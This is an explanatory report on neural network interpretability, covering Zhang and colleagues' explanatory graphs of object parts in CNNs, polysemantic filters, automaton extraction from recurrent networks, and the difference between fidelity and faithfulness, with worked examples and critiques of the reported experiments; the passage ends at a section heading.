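# Explanatory graphs and interpretable representation learning for convolutional and recurrent networks

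## What is being explained, and what kind of explanation is sought

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the file can read a trained network's weights, but reading them does not show why the network labels one photograph a horse and another a cow. Explanatory graphs and interpretable representation learning are two approaches to that problem. An explanatory graph is a layered graph that researchers derive from a trained image network. Its nodes stand for recurring parts of objects, such as an ear or a muzzle, and its edges record which parts appear together and where. Interpretable representation learning changes the training itself so that units inside the network have meanings a person can name.

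The work concerns convolutional networks, used mostly for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text. For recurrent networks, the readable structure is usually a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The structures found for either kind of network can make sense to a reader, and even predict the network's answers, without matching the computation that produces them.

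### Filters and feature maps

A convolutional network treats an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map. Here is a tiny image with a bright block at the upper right, and a filter whose weights subtract left from right:

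```
image          filter        feature map

0 0 1 1        -1  1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1        -1  1         0 2 0
0 0 1 1                      0 1 0
0 0 0 0
```

The top middle entry of the map comes from the patch with 0 on the left and 1 on the right in both rows: (−1)(0) + (1)(1) + (−1)(0) + (1)(1) = 2. The sum is 0 over flat areas and 1 at the lower corner of the block, where the edge fills only half the patch. So this filter detects vertical edges, and its feature map shows where they are. Real layers usually replace negative sums with zero and have hundreds of filters. Many papers call a feature map a "channel". A filter in the second layer takes all the first layer's feature maps as input, so it can combine edges into curves, and filters in later layers can respond to wheels or ears.

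Those deeper filters often stand for more than one thing, though ideally each would stand for only one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, give the example of a filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a stranger mixture: a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to maximise the unit's response, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and this report uses "mixed filter" for the convolutional case.

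A filter can easily mix different patterns because its response is a sum, and different terms can make that sum large. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced this in ResNet-50, another image classifier, where one channel responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. For each class, they computed how much every channel in the layer below contributes to the mixed channel. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same channels in the same proportions. They then replaced the mixed channel with two copies, deleting from each the incoming weights that mattered mainly for the other class, and added a third channel to cancel whatever the copies shared, so that the network's output stayed the same. Across all the mixed channels they identified in that layer, one copy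 averaged 114% of the original response on images of its own class and −9% on images of the other, while the second copy averaged 125% and −21%.

Why training produces mixed filters is less settled. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions need not be at right angles, provided that each feature is rare and the network can tolerate some interference. For example, three features can share two channels if their directions are 120 degrees apart. But filters can also be mixed when there are no more features than channels. If two features are stored in two channels along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, each channel still responds to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that mixed units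 also arise in networks with spare capacity, so a mixed filter does not prove superposition.

Superposition is a poor explanation for a filter that responds to both a horse's head and its neck. It works best for things that seldom appear together, like clocks and cauliflower, but a horse's head and neck appear together in nearly every picture of a horse. A likelier explanation is that the training objective concerns the label "horse" and doesn't penalise a filter for responding to two parts of the animal.

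Mixed filters make a network hard to interpret one connection at a time. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The inputs that excite a unit most are also an unreliable guide to its meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 finding, from a language model rather than an image network, that the top-activating examples for random directions show coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

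### Hidden states and finite automata

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If $x_t$ is the element at step $t$ and $h_t$ the hidden state after it, then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

with the same function $f$ at every step. In the simplest version, which Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, set out, $f$ is a linear map followed by a squashing function: $h_t = \tanh(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b)$. Training finds the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. Later designs such as the LSTM and the GRU add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives and how much new information enters. At the end of the sequence the network computes its answer from the last hidden state. Everything it has retained about the sequence sits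 in that one vector, whose individual numbers have no evident meaning.

A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads symbols, but it has only finitely many states. The table gives the five elements that define it, along with the automaton for parity, which accepts a string of 0s and 1s exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

| Element | Symbol | Parity automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Σ | 0 and 1 |
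| Set of states | Q | Even, Odd |
| Start state | S | Even |
| Accepting states | F | Odd |
| Transitions | δ: Q × Σ → Q | on 0, stay; on 1, switch |

The automaton can be drawn as two circles labeled Even and Odd. Each circle has an arrow marked 0 that loops to itself and an arrow marked 1 that leads to the other circle. A second ring around Odd marks it as accepting. On the string 1011, the automaton starts in Even and passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd. It accepts the string because it ends in Odd.

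Like the network's $f$, the transition rule δ takes an old state and a symbol and returns a new state, which makes automata natural candidates for explaining recurrent networks. This similarity does not guarantee that a suitable automaton exists. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a proof that recurrent networks can in principle match a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, and no finite automaton can do that.

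### Heat maps and structures

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. A common method works backwards from the output to compute how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

Zhang and Zhu's (2018) survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, shows both the use and the limits of heat maps. It describes a network that scores photographs of faces for the attribute "lipstick". Masking the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly altered the score, and heat maps traced the score to unrelated parts of the face. A network may, for example, rely on features of the eyes because they tend to accompany lipstick in the training photographs. Heat maps can expose such reliance, which accuracy on ordinary test photographs would not reveal. But they do not show what the network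 detects around the eyes, which could be mascara or the shape of the brow, or how it combines that evidence with the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue more generally that heat maps can pick out influential regions but do not reveal how a network represents the pixels internally or uses them from layer to layer. They add that some of the methods are insensitive to the network's parameters, which is a serious defect in methods meant to explain those parameters.

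A structured explanation identifies units inside the network, assigns each a meaning, and states how they combine. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many patterns each filter responds to, which patterns are active together when a given object part is present, and how those patterns are arranged relative to one another. An explanatory graph records the answers for a whole category of images, whereas a heat map covers a single image. An automaton extracted from a recurrent network similarly specifies what the hidden state retains and how each symbol changes it. Explanations that specify this much can be wrong in more ways than simpler ones.

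Post-hoc extraction derives such a structure from a network that is already trained. The alternative is to train the network to be interpretable, using an architecture or a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that forces internal units to have readable meanings. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) took this second approach in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, adding a term to the loss that pushes each filter towards one part of one kind of object. They accepted that this might slightly reduce accuracy. Because this approach produces a different network, it reveals little about how an existing system reaches its decisions, but someone choosing what to build may still prefer it.

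Some recent work falls between the two routes by rewriting a trained network without changing what it computes. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split a mixed unit into subunits whose weights add up exactly to the original weights, so the output cannot change. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features and reproduce them only approximately. With such approximate methods, clearer meanings have tended to come with a worse match to the original network.

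### Simulation by hand, fidelity and faithfulness

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a strict standard for how readable a structure must be, called simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The parity automaton easily meets this standard. Hou and Zhou appeal to it when they call automata interpretable, but whether a model meets it depends on the model's size, and Lipton states explicitly that no type of model meets it automatically. A deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, although even in an enormous tree, the path that one input takes can be short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the standard and limits the depth of its decision trees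 to keep them simulatable.

An explanatory graph fails by that standard. Zhang and Zhu describe tens of thousands of nodes, which summarise tens of millions of units in the feature maps but are still far too many for a person to work through by hand. At most, the graph could have the weaker property that Lipton calls decomposability, where each part taken alone has an intuitive explanation.

Being able to follow a model by hand is also no evidence that it is the right model of the network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted structure gives the same output as the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes how the network computes that output. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. For example, someone might explain the lipstick network with the rule "answer yes if the lips are painted". In a collection of photographs where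 painted lips and made-up eyes nearly always go together, the rule and the network will agree almost every time, so fidelity is high. But if the network bases its answer on the eyes, the rule is wrong about the computation, and covering the painted lips in a photograph would change the rule's answer but not the network's.

Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input-output behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to do more than compare outputs on ordinary inputs. Writers use "faithfulness" loosely, however. Bağcı and colleagues, for example, use "functional faithfulness" to mean that the network's behaviour is preserved, which is closer to fidelity.

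Faithfulness also depends on how detailed a description one wants. A recurrent network could solve parity by keeping a running count of the 1s and checking at the end whether the count is odd. The two-state automaton agrees with this network on every string whose count fits in the hidden state. It also describes the network's internal state correctly at a coarse level, because every count is either even or odd. But it omits the count itself, so one cannot predict from it that the network will fail on strings with more 1s than the hidden state can represent.

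### Two origins

Automaton extraction is the older line of work. Omlin and Giles recount that Cleeremans and colleagues concluded in 1989 that clusters of hidden states can represent the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. Giles, Miller and colleagues then extracted complete automata in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated another method in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, trained small networks on 1,000 strings labelled by it, extracted several candidate automata, and chose a small one that kept recurring. They compared their choice with the original automaton only after making it, and it was correct. The networks misclassified a small share, usually under 1%, of the 65,535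 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted automaton made no errors. The researchers reported that the automaton outperformed its network. As an explanation of the network, however, the automaton is not fully faithful, because it describes the grammar better than it describes the network. The gap can widen with string length. In later experiments by Omlin and Giles, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and about 4.6% of strings of 100, which they attributed to internal states that become unstable as the string goes on. Barez and colleagues now count this early work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations.

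Quanshi Zhang, Song-Chun Zhu and their colleagues developed the vision programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2017 and 2018. Zhang and Zhu's survey covers methods that visualise what a unit responds to, methods that diagnose flaws such as the lipstick shortcut, methods that separate mixed filters into graphs and decision trees, and networks built with readable middle layers. It also discusses the prospect of people teaching networks through those layers with very few labelled examples, which motivated the programme as much as trust did. Zhang and colleagues were dissatisfied with the visualisation methods of the time because, when a filter responds to several patterns, searching for the image with the strongest response tends to show only one of them or produce a jumble. A rival approach examined only the top 0.5% of each filter's activations. Zhang and colleagues wanted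 to explain the weak responses as well as the strong ones, and to separate all the part patterns in a filter without anyone having to label the parts first.

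## Explanatory graphs of object parts in convolutional networks

A mixed filter's feature map contains only a number at each position. If the filter responds to both the head and the neck of a horse, the two responses come from the same weights, and their sizes do not reveal which part produced which. Zhang and colleagues told them apart by the responses of other filters nearby. They assumed that when a filter responds to a real part of an animal, other filters respond to neighbouring parts, at distances that stay roughly the same from one picture to the next. A response to a patch of grass has no such regular neighbours. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method at greater length and tests it against more competing methods.

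The graph has one layer for each convolutional layer that the researchers choose to explain. Each node, or part pattern, belongs to a single filter. Each edge connects a node to one in the layer above and records the usual displacement between them. Nodes in the upper layers tend to represent large parts, and nodes in the lower layers represent smaller, simpler shapes within those parts. Zhang and Zhu compare the graph to a dictionary because each image triggers only a small subset of its nodes.

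### A feature map as a scatter of points

Zhang and colleagues treat a feature map as if it recorded how many points had landed at each position. They call the points "activation entities". A unit $x$ is one cell of one filter's feature map. If its normalised response is $f_x$, the number of points there is

$$F(x) = \beta \cdot \max\{f_x, 0\}$$

where β is a constant, which they set to 1. A negative response counts as no points and a response of 3 counts as three points in the same place.

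This lets them use a mixture model, a standard statistical tool for data that come from several overlapping sources. A Gaussian mixture, for example, explains a scatter of points as a few bell-shaped clusters and estimates where each cluster has its centre. In the explanatory graph, each cluster is a part pattern. For filter $d$ in layer $L$, the researchers fix the number of patterns in advance at $N_{L,d}$ and add a dummy component, $V_{\text{none}}$, to absorb noise. The probability of a point at position $p_x$ is then

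$$P(p_x \mid R_{L+1}, \theta_L) = \sum_{V \in \Omega_{L,d} \cup \{V_{\text{none}}\}} P(V)\, P(p_x \mid V, R_{L+1}, \theta_L)$$

Here $\Omega_{L,d}$ is the set of nodes for that filter, and $R_{L+1}$ contains the positions that the method has already found for nodes in the layer above. The parameters still to be learned, $\theta_L$, are each node's usual position and its connections to that layer. Every component has the same weight, $P(V) = 1/(N_{L,d}+1)$.

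A unit with $F(x)$ points contributes its probability $F(x)$ times, so the likelihood of the layer's whole set of feature maps, $X_L$, is

$$P(X_L \mid R_{L+1}, \theta_L) = \prod_{x \in X_L} P(p_x \mid R_{L+1}, \theta_L)^{F(x)}$$

Learning means finding the $\theta_L$ that maximizes the product of these likelihoods over all training images. The exponent gives strong responses more weight, but weak ones still contribute.

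The neighbouring parts enter through the term $P(p_x \mid V, R_{L+1}, \theta_L)$. Each node $V$ has a set $E_V$ of $M$ parents in the layer above. Let $\mu_V$ be the node's prior position, meaning its usual place in the picture, and let $p_{V'}$ be the place where parent $V'$ has turned up in the current image. The parent's prediction for the node is its own position plus the usual displacement between the two:

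$$\mu_{V' \to V} = p_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'})$$

The method puts a Gaussian around each parent's prediction and multiplies the Gaussians together:

$$P(p_x \mid V, R_{L+1}, \theta_L) = \gamma \prod_{V' \in E_V} \mathcal{N}(p_x \mid \mu_{V' \to V}, \sigma_{V'}^2)^{1/M}$$

The constant γ makes the probabilities sum to roughly 1. The exponent $1/M$ keeps the prediction from becoming too precise. Without it, fifteen parents of equal variance would make the prediction's variance fifteen times smaller. For the noise component, the researchers replace the product with the constant τ = 0.1 at every position. A point therefore counts mostly as noise when it lies far from where any of the filter's nodes should be.

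The only information these formulas use about the image's appearance at $p_x$ is that this particular filter responded there. Two nodes of the same filter differ only in their position relative to their parents. The method would therefore count a patch of texture that always appears in the same place on the animal as a part, and could treat a real part that moves freely as noise.

### A child with two parents

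Take a single row of pixels and a node with two parents whose Gaussians have the same variance, σ². The parents have prior positions 30 and 70, and the node has prior position 50. In a new image the parents turn up at 34 and 72. The first parent predicts 34 + (50 − 30) = 54 for the child, and the second predicts 72 + (50 − 70) = 52. With $M = 2$, the method takes the square root of each Gaussian and multiplies the results. Leaving out constants, this gives

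$$e^{-(x-54)^2/4\sigma^2} \cdot e^{-(x-52)^2/4\sigma^2} = e^{-1/2\sigma^2} \cdot e^{-(x-53)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The first factor on the right does not depend on $x$, and the second is a Gaussian of the original width centred on 53. The parents have moved by 4 and 2, so the method expects the child to have moved by their average, 3. When parents have different variances, the more reliable ones count for more:

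$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{V'} (p_{V'} - \mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'} 1/\sigma_{V'}^2}$$

To locate a node in an image, the method scores every unit in the filter's feature map and takes the highest. The score is the response multiplied by the positional term:

$$S_{V \to x} = F(x)\, P(p_x \mid V, R_{L+1}, \theta_L)$$

Suppose the filter has two peaks in this image and σ is 4. Constant factors are the same for both peaks, so they don't affect the comparison.

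| | Peak A | Peak B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 54 | 47 |
| Response $F(x)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Distance from expected position, 53 | 1 | 6 |
| Positional term | 0.969 | 0.325 |
| Score | 1.94 | 0.97 |

The method chooses peak A, even though peak B is stronger and closer to the node's prior position of 50. If it had ignored the parents and centred the Gaussian on 50, peak B would have scored 2.26 and peak A 1.21.

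This rule always returns a unit, even when the part is not visible, so only a low score indicates that the part is absent. Zhang and colleagues chose a score cut-off for each use, keeping the top-scoring half of the nodes for heat maps and the top tenth for image reconstruction. The rule can also assign two nodes of the same filter to the same peak.

The shift Δ captures horizontal and vertical movement but not changes of size. Suppose the animal appears 1.5 times as large, scaled around position 50, so that its parents move from 30 to 20 and from 70 to 80. These movements cancel out, so the method predicts that a child stays at its prior position. This is correct for a child at 50, but a child with prior position 90 is at 110 in the enlarged animal.

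### Learning from the top layer down

Nodes in the top layer have no parents, so the researchers give them a dummy parent fixed at position zero. This reduces the positional term to a single Gaussian around $\mu_V$, a fixed position in the image. After learning the top layer, the method locates those nodes in every training image and uses their positions to learn the layer below. It repeats this process down to the lowest layer.

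For each layer, learning starts from random prior positions and no real parents, and repeats these steps $T = 20$ times:

1. For every unit, work out how probable it is that each of the filter's nodes accounts for the response there. By Bayes' rule, $P(V \mid p_x)$ is the node's share of the sum in the mixture model.
2. Move each node's prior position towards the responses it accounts for.
3. Choose the node's $M = 15$ parents from the layer above. The choice is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step instead of comparing every possible set of fifteen.

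For the Gaussians used here, the second step amounts to

$$\mu_V \leftarrow \mu_V + \eta \sum_{I,\,x} P(V \mid p_x)\, F(x)\, \frac{p_x - \mu_V - \Delta_{I,V}}{\tilde\sigma_V^2}$$

where η is a step size, the sum runs over all images $I$ and units $x$, and $\tilde\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the combined Gaussian. In the example, the method expected the child at 53 and found it at 54. If the same gap of +1 recurred in most images, the prior position would creep up from 50 towards 51. The procedure resembles expectation-maximisation, a common algorithm for mixture models, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the clusters. Algorithms of this kind can settle on different solutions from different random starts, and none of the experiments checks whether two runs on the same network give the same graph.

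For VGG-16, an image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers, Zhang and colleagues built a graph from the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth layers, which have 512 filters each. They used 40 patterns per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. Each node below the top layer has fifteen parents, which gives 768,000 edges. To draw such a graph legibly, they showed 1% of the nodes with 10% of their edges. For two residual networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, they used three layers with 40, 20 and 10 patterns per filter, which gives 15,360 nodes. They also built a graph for the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to generate images.

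### Whether a node keeps to one part

The graph is useful as an explanation only if each node stands for the same part in every picture. Zhang and colleagues measured this consistency in two ways, both using networks trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs.

The first measure, location instability, relies on landmarks that people had marked on the head, back and tail of each bird. If a node always lands on the beak, its distance from the head landmark should hardly change between photographs, and its distances from the back and tail should not change much either. In each image $I$ the researchers measured the distance from the node's position to each landmark, divided by the image diagonal. They then averaged the three standard deviations:

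$$\text{instability} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d_I^{\text{head}})} + \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d_I^{\text{back}})} + \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(d_I^{\text{tail}})}\right)$$

They compared graph nodes with raw filters, taking the position of each filter's strongest response as the part it had detected.

| Network | Raw filters | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
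| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |

In VGG-16, a node's distance from a landmark typically varied by about 6% of the image diagonal, compared with 14% for a raw filter. The figures for two older methods of finding mid-level patterns were 13.41% and 22.91%.

These are large differences, but the comparison favours the graph because the learning procedure selects for stable positions and the metric rewards them. A raw filter's strongest response can fall anywhere in the picture, whereas a node's score penalises every unit far from the expected place. In the top layer of the ResNet graphs, ten nodes share a filter's feature map of 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so they could do fairly well just by dividing the map into neighbourhoods. A detector that ignored the image and always returned the centre of a tight crop around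 a bird would have distances that varied only as much as the birds' poses and proportions. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising parts.

The selection of nodes adds to the problem. For each method, the researchers took the 500 top-scoring patterns, which is under 1% of the nodes in the VGG-16 graph but about 12% of the network's 4,224 filters. They measured each pattern on the 20 images where it scored highest. Since a node's score includes the positional term, these tend to be images where the node was close to its expected position.

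The second measure, part purity, is a more independent test because it relies on human judgement of the image patches. For each node, the researchers ranked all images by the node's score and kept the top $K$, choosing $K$ so that those images made up about 30% of the node's total score. Human raters looked at the region found in each image and counted how many showed the same part. For comparison, they also judged two versions of the raw filters, one using all the responses in the feature map and the other only its highest peak. A graph has many more nodes than the layer has filters, so the researchers also averaged over only as many top-scoring nodes as there were filters. The graph nodes were purer than the raw filters, whose regions mixed several parts.

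The purity result is good evidence that the method separates the patterns mixed in at least some filters. But it covers only the strongest detections, and one claimed advantage of the graph was that it would also explain weaker responses. Raters did not assess whether a node still means the same thing in the images that supply the other 70% of its score.

### Locating heads from three examples

Nodes have no names. To find out whether they were useful for anything, Zhang and colleagues attached some of them to the label "head" and tried to locate heads in new pictures, with only three labelled heads per kind of animal. They made the connection with an And-Or graph, a hierarchical model in which an AND node combines all its children and an OR node chooses one of them. (It has little to do with the AND and OR interactions that other researchers use to break down a single prediction, despite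 the similar name.) The model has four levels:

| Level | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic part, such as "head" | OR | Chooses the best-scoring template |
| Template, such as one pose of the head | AND | Adds up the scores of its nodes and averages their position estimates |
| Node from the explanatory graph | OR | Chooses the best-scoring unit in its filter's feature map |
| Unit | Terminal | Supplies its score $S_{V \to x}$ |

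Each labelled head produced one template. The researchers ran the explanatory graph on the labelled picture and ranked every node by its score multiplied by a Gaussian centred on the head. They kept the top 10% of nodes for two datasets and the top 40% for the third, and stored the displacement from each node to the head. In a new picture, adding each retained node's stored displacement to its detected position gives an estimate of the head's position. The template's prediction is the average of these estimates.

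The results below are normalised distances between predicted and true positions, so lower is better. VOC Part covers six kinds of animal and ILSVRC Animal-Part covers thirty.

| Method | CUB birds | VOC Part | ILSVRC Animal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph with And-Or graph | 0.0862 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| And-Or graph from units chosen with part labels | 0.0915 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Selected raw filters | 0.2333 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
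| Linear classifier on image patches | 0.3120 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN detector, fine-tuned on objects, then parts | 0.4131 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

On birds, the graph's error was 63% lower than that of the best outside method, which located parts with selected filters from the network. Extra training does not explain the gap, because that method's error rose to 0.3269 when the researchers fine-tuned its network on the same object images. On VOC Part, the graph's average error was 27% lower than that of the next-best outside method, the linear classifier. On cows, however, the graph's error was 0.258, higher than the 0.220 for selected raw filters.

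The second row of the table shows the group's own earlier method, which also uses an And-Or graph but picks units from the network with the help of part labels. Zhang and colleagues correctly emphasise that the explanatory graph did better without such labels, which is of practical interest. But the margins are only 6% on birds, 7% on ILSVRC and 0.1% on VOC Part. Most of the advantage over the outside methods therefore seems to come from the And-Or graph and its pooling of many weak clues, which both methods share, and little from the explanatory graph.

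Each template pools thousands of nodes, with 6,144 for birds (10% of the VGG-16 graph) and 24,576 for VOC Part (40%). The Gaussian used to select them has a standard deviation of 0.3 times the image width, so nodes well outside the head can qualify. Averaging their estimates cancels out many individual errors. The final position can be accurate even when a typical node is unreliable, or when it represents a shoulder from which the head's position can be estimated.

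The results are more uneven under a stricter score, which counts a prediction as correct only if the intersection of the predicted and true boxes is at least half the size of their union. The explanatory graph averaged 20.3% correct on VOC Part and 39.1% on ILSVRC, ahead of the best competitor's 15.5% and 31.9%. Zhang and colleagues write that detection methods did better in very few cases, which they attribute to those methods also estimating a part's size, while the And-Or graph finds only its centre. But their figures show at least one competitor beating the graph on three of the six VOC animals (cows, horses and sheep) and on 12 of the 30 in ILSVRC.

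### The missing link to the class score

None of these experiments tests whether the parts that the nodes represent affect the network's decision. A node could represent a horse's ear perfectly in every picture even if ears had no effect on whether the network output the label "horse". The graph does not output a label, so one cannot calculate its fidelity.

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed images from the graph. They kept the top 10% of nodes, set to zero every response those nodes did not account for, and passed the edited feature maps to a separate network that turns feature maps into images. The reconstructions preserved the animal but lost the background and fine detail. To test whether the classifier relied on these responses, the researchers could have passed the same edited maps through its remaining layers and checked whether the score for "horse" stayed high. They could also have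 deleted only the responses assigned to the nodes and checked whether the score fell.

The group later added a variant that uses the class score, $y$, to choose units. It picks the unit with the largest value of $|f_x \cdot \partial y / \partial f_x|$, an estimate of how much the unit influences the output, instead of the one with the best positional score. The group showed image patches chosen by this variant and included it in the purity ratings. These evaluations test whether influential units correspond to consistent parts, but not how much of the class score depends on the nodes.

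The edges are even less directly tied to the network's computation. The learning procedure uses only feature maps and positions, not the weights that connect one layer's filters to the next. It connects two nodes if the position of one helps to predict the position of the other. Suppose one filter responds to horses' ears and a filter in the next layer responds to their muzzles. The graph may join them because ears and muzzles keep a steady distance, even if the weight between the two filters is zero. An edge is therefore evidence that two patterns occur together in pictures of horses, which may reflect how horses look more than how the network works. Later researchers built graphs whose edges represent causal influence or attribution.

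Zhang and colleagues compared heat maps of where their graph's nodes fell with saliency maps produced by a method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM concentrated on the most distinctive parts of the animal, while the graph's maps covered all the animal's parts fairly evenly. The researchers considered this an advantage of the graph. Even coverage is useful for making an inventory of the patterns a network can detect, but it is not much help in explaining why the network classified a particular animal as a horse.

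### What the method takes for granted

The researchers first cropped every image to the animal, using boxes that people had drawn. For each category, they then fine-tuned a VGG-16 or residual network to separate that animal from background images, and built a graph for the resulting network. The method depends heavily on this cropping. Top-layer nodes have fixed prior positions in the picture and the rest of the graph is positioned relative to them, so an animal of any size or position would violate the model's assumptions from the first layer on. Training on one animal at a time also makes the network simpler than the classifiers people use. The group later built a graph for a network that distinguishes six kinds of animal from fourteen other categories, and found that a node usually represented a part that several of the animals share. They illustrated this with image patches but did not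 repeat the measurements.

The number of patterns per filter is also fixed in advance, which is awkward because the first question Zhang and colleagues set out to answer was how many patterns each filter has. The method cannot discover this number, since every filter in a given layer receives the same number of nodes, such as 40 or 20, whether it responds to one part or to many. Most mixture models can at least shrink the weight of an unneeded component, but here all weights stay equal. If a filter detects a single part, its spare nodes can only cluster around that part or settle on something else.

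Texture is a more serious problem for the explanatory graph. The model assigns responses without a stable position to its noise component, and coat patterns, fur and feathers spread across an animal often lack one. A network might recognise a zebra mainly by its stripes, but the graph would then describe the ears and legs and treat the stripes as noise. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of what the network has learned and say that separating out textures remains difficult. The group later acknowledged that the network's final layers use textures as well as parts, and so draw on much richer information than the graph contains.

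### What the group did next

In the talk *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang (2019) set a more demanding goal than the explanatory graph had met: to explain most of the information in a network, perhaps 70% to 90%, and to state how much remains unexplained. He imagined a layer in which 83% of the information represents object parts, 7% represents textures and 10% has no interpretation. The explanatory graph does not provide this breakdown because its noise component combines textures with everything else that lacks a stable position.

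One of the projects in the talk does produce a figure of this kind. The group trained a second network, the explainer, to reproduce the feature maps of the network under study. The explainer has two tracks, one restricted to features that represent object parts and one with ordinary features, and it combines them as

$$x = p \cdot x_{\text{interpretable}} + (1-p) \cdot x_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Training maximizes $p$ while keeping the reconstruction accurate. The final value of $p$ estimates the share of the layer that object parts can account for.

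The group also moved away from splitting filters after training. The first version of *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) argues that training itself must separate the filters for each to have a clear meaning, and it uses a network whose upper filters each respond to one region of the object. This requires an extra term in the training loss but removes the need to guess how many patterns each filter contains. In the published version, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) also estimate how much each filter contributed to the prediction for a given image, the question that the explanatory graph had left open. For example, they estimate the share of the score that comes from a filter for the nape of a bird's neck.

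## Training convolutional filters to represent single object parts

An explanatory graph separates a filter's mixed responses after training. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the mixing by adding a term to the training loss. The term penalises a filter in the upper layers for responding at several places on an animal or to several kinds of animal. They called the result an interpretable convolutional neural network (CNN). The training images have class labels but no part labels, and each filter comes to represent a part during training.

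### Templates and masking

The method compares each filter's feature map with a set of fixed grids called templates. Let $x$ be the map after the layer has replaced negative responses with zero, and let it have $n \times n$ positions. There is one positive template for each position $\mu$ where the part might appear. It peaks at $\mu$ and falls off with distance:

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

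The distance $\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1$ counts horizontal and vertical steps. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to $0.5/n^2$. An additional negative template, $T^-$, has the value −τ everywhere and represents images that do not contain the part.

For each image, the network finds the strongest response in the map and selects the positive template that peaks there. It multiplies the map by this template at each position and replaces negative products with zero. In the 5 × 5 example below, a filter responds to a cat's head at the upper left and more weakly to a leg at the lower right. Dividing the template and the result by τ keeps the numbers readable.

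```
feature map      template / τ                    masked map / τ

0 2 0 0 0        -0.6  0.2 -0.6 -1.0 -1.0        0.0 0.4 0.0 0.0 0.0
1 5 2 0 0         0.2  1.0  0.2 -0.6 -1.0        0.2 5.0 0.4 0.0 0.0
0 1 0 0 0        -0.6  0.2 -0.6 -1.0 -1.0        0.0 0.2 0.0 0.0 0.0
0 0 0 1 0        -1.0 -0.6 -1.0 -1.0 -1.0        0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0
0 0 0 3 1        -1.0 -1.0 -1.0 -1.0 -1.0        0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0 0.0
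```

The template keeps the filter's response to the head and removes its response to the leg. With β = 4, it keeps only responses less than $n/4$ steps from the peak, which is at most 25 of the 196 positions on a 14 × 14 map. The next layer therefore receives one small patch from each filter, even if the filter still responds to both parts. The network applies a positive template to every image, including those without a cat, because the label is not available at test time.

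### What the filter loss penalises

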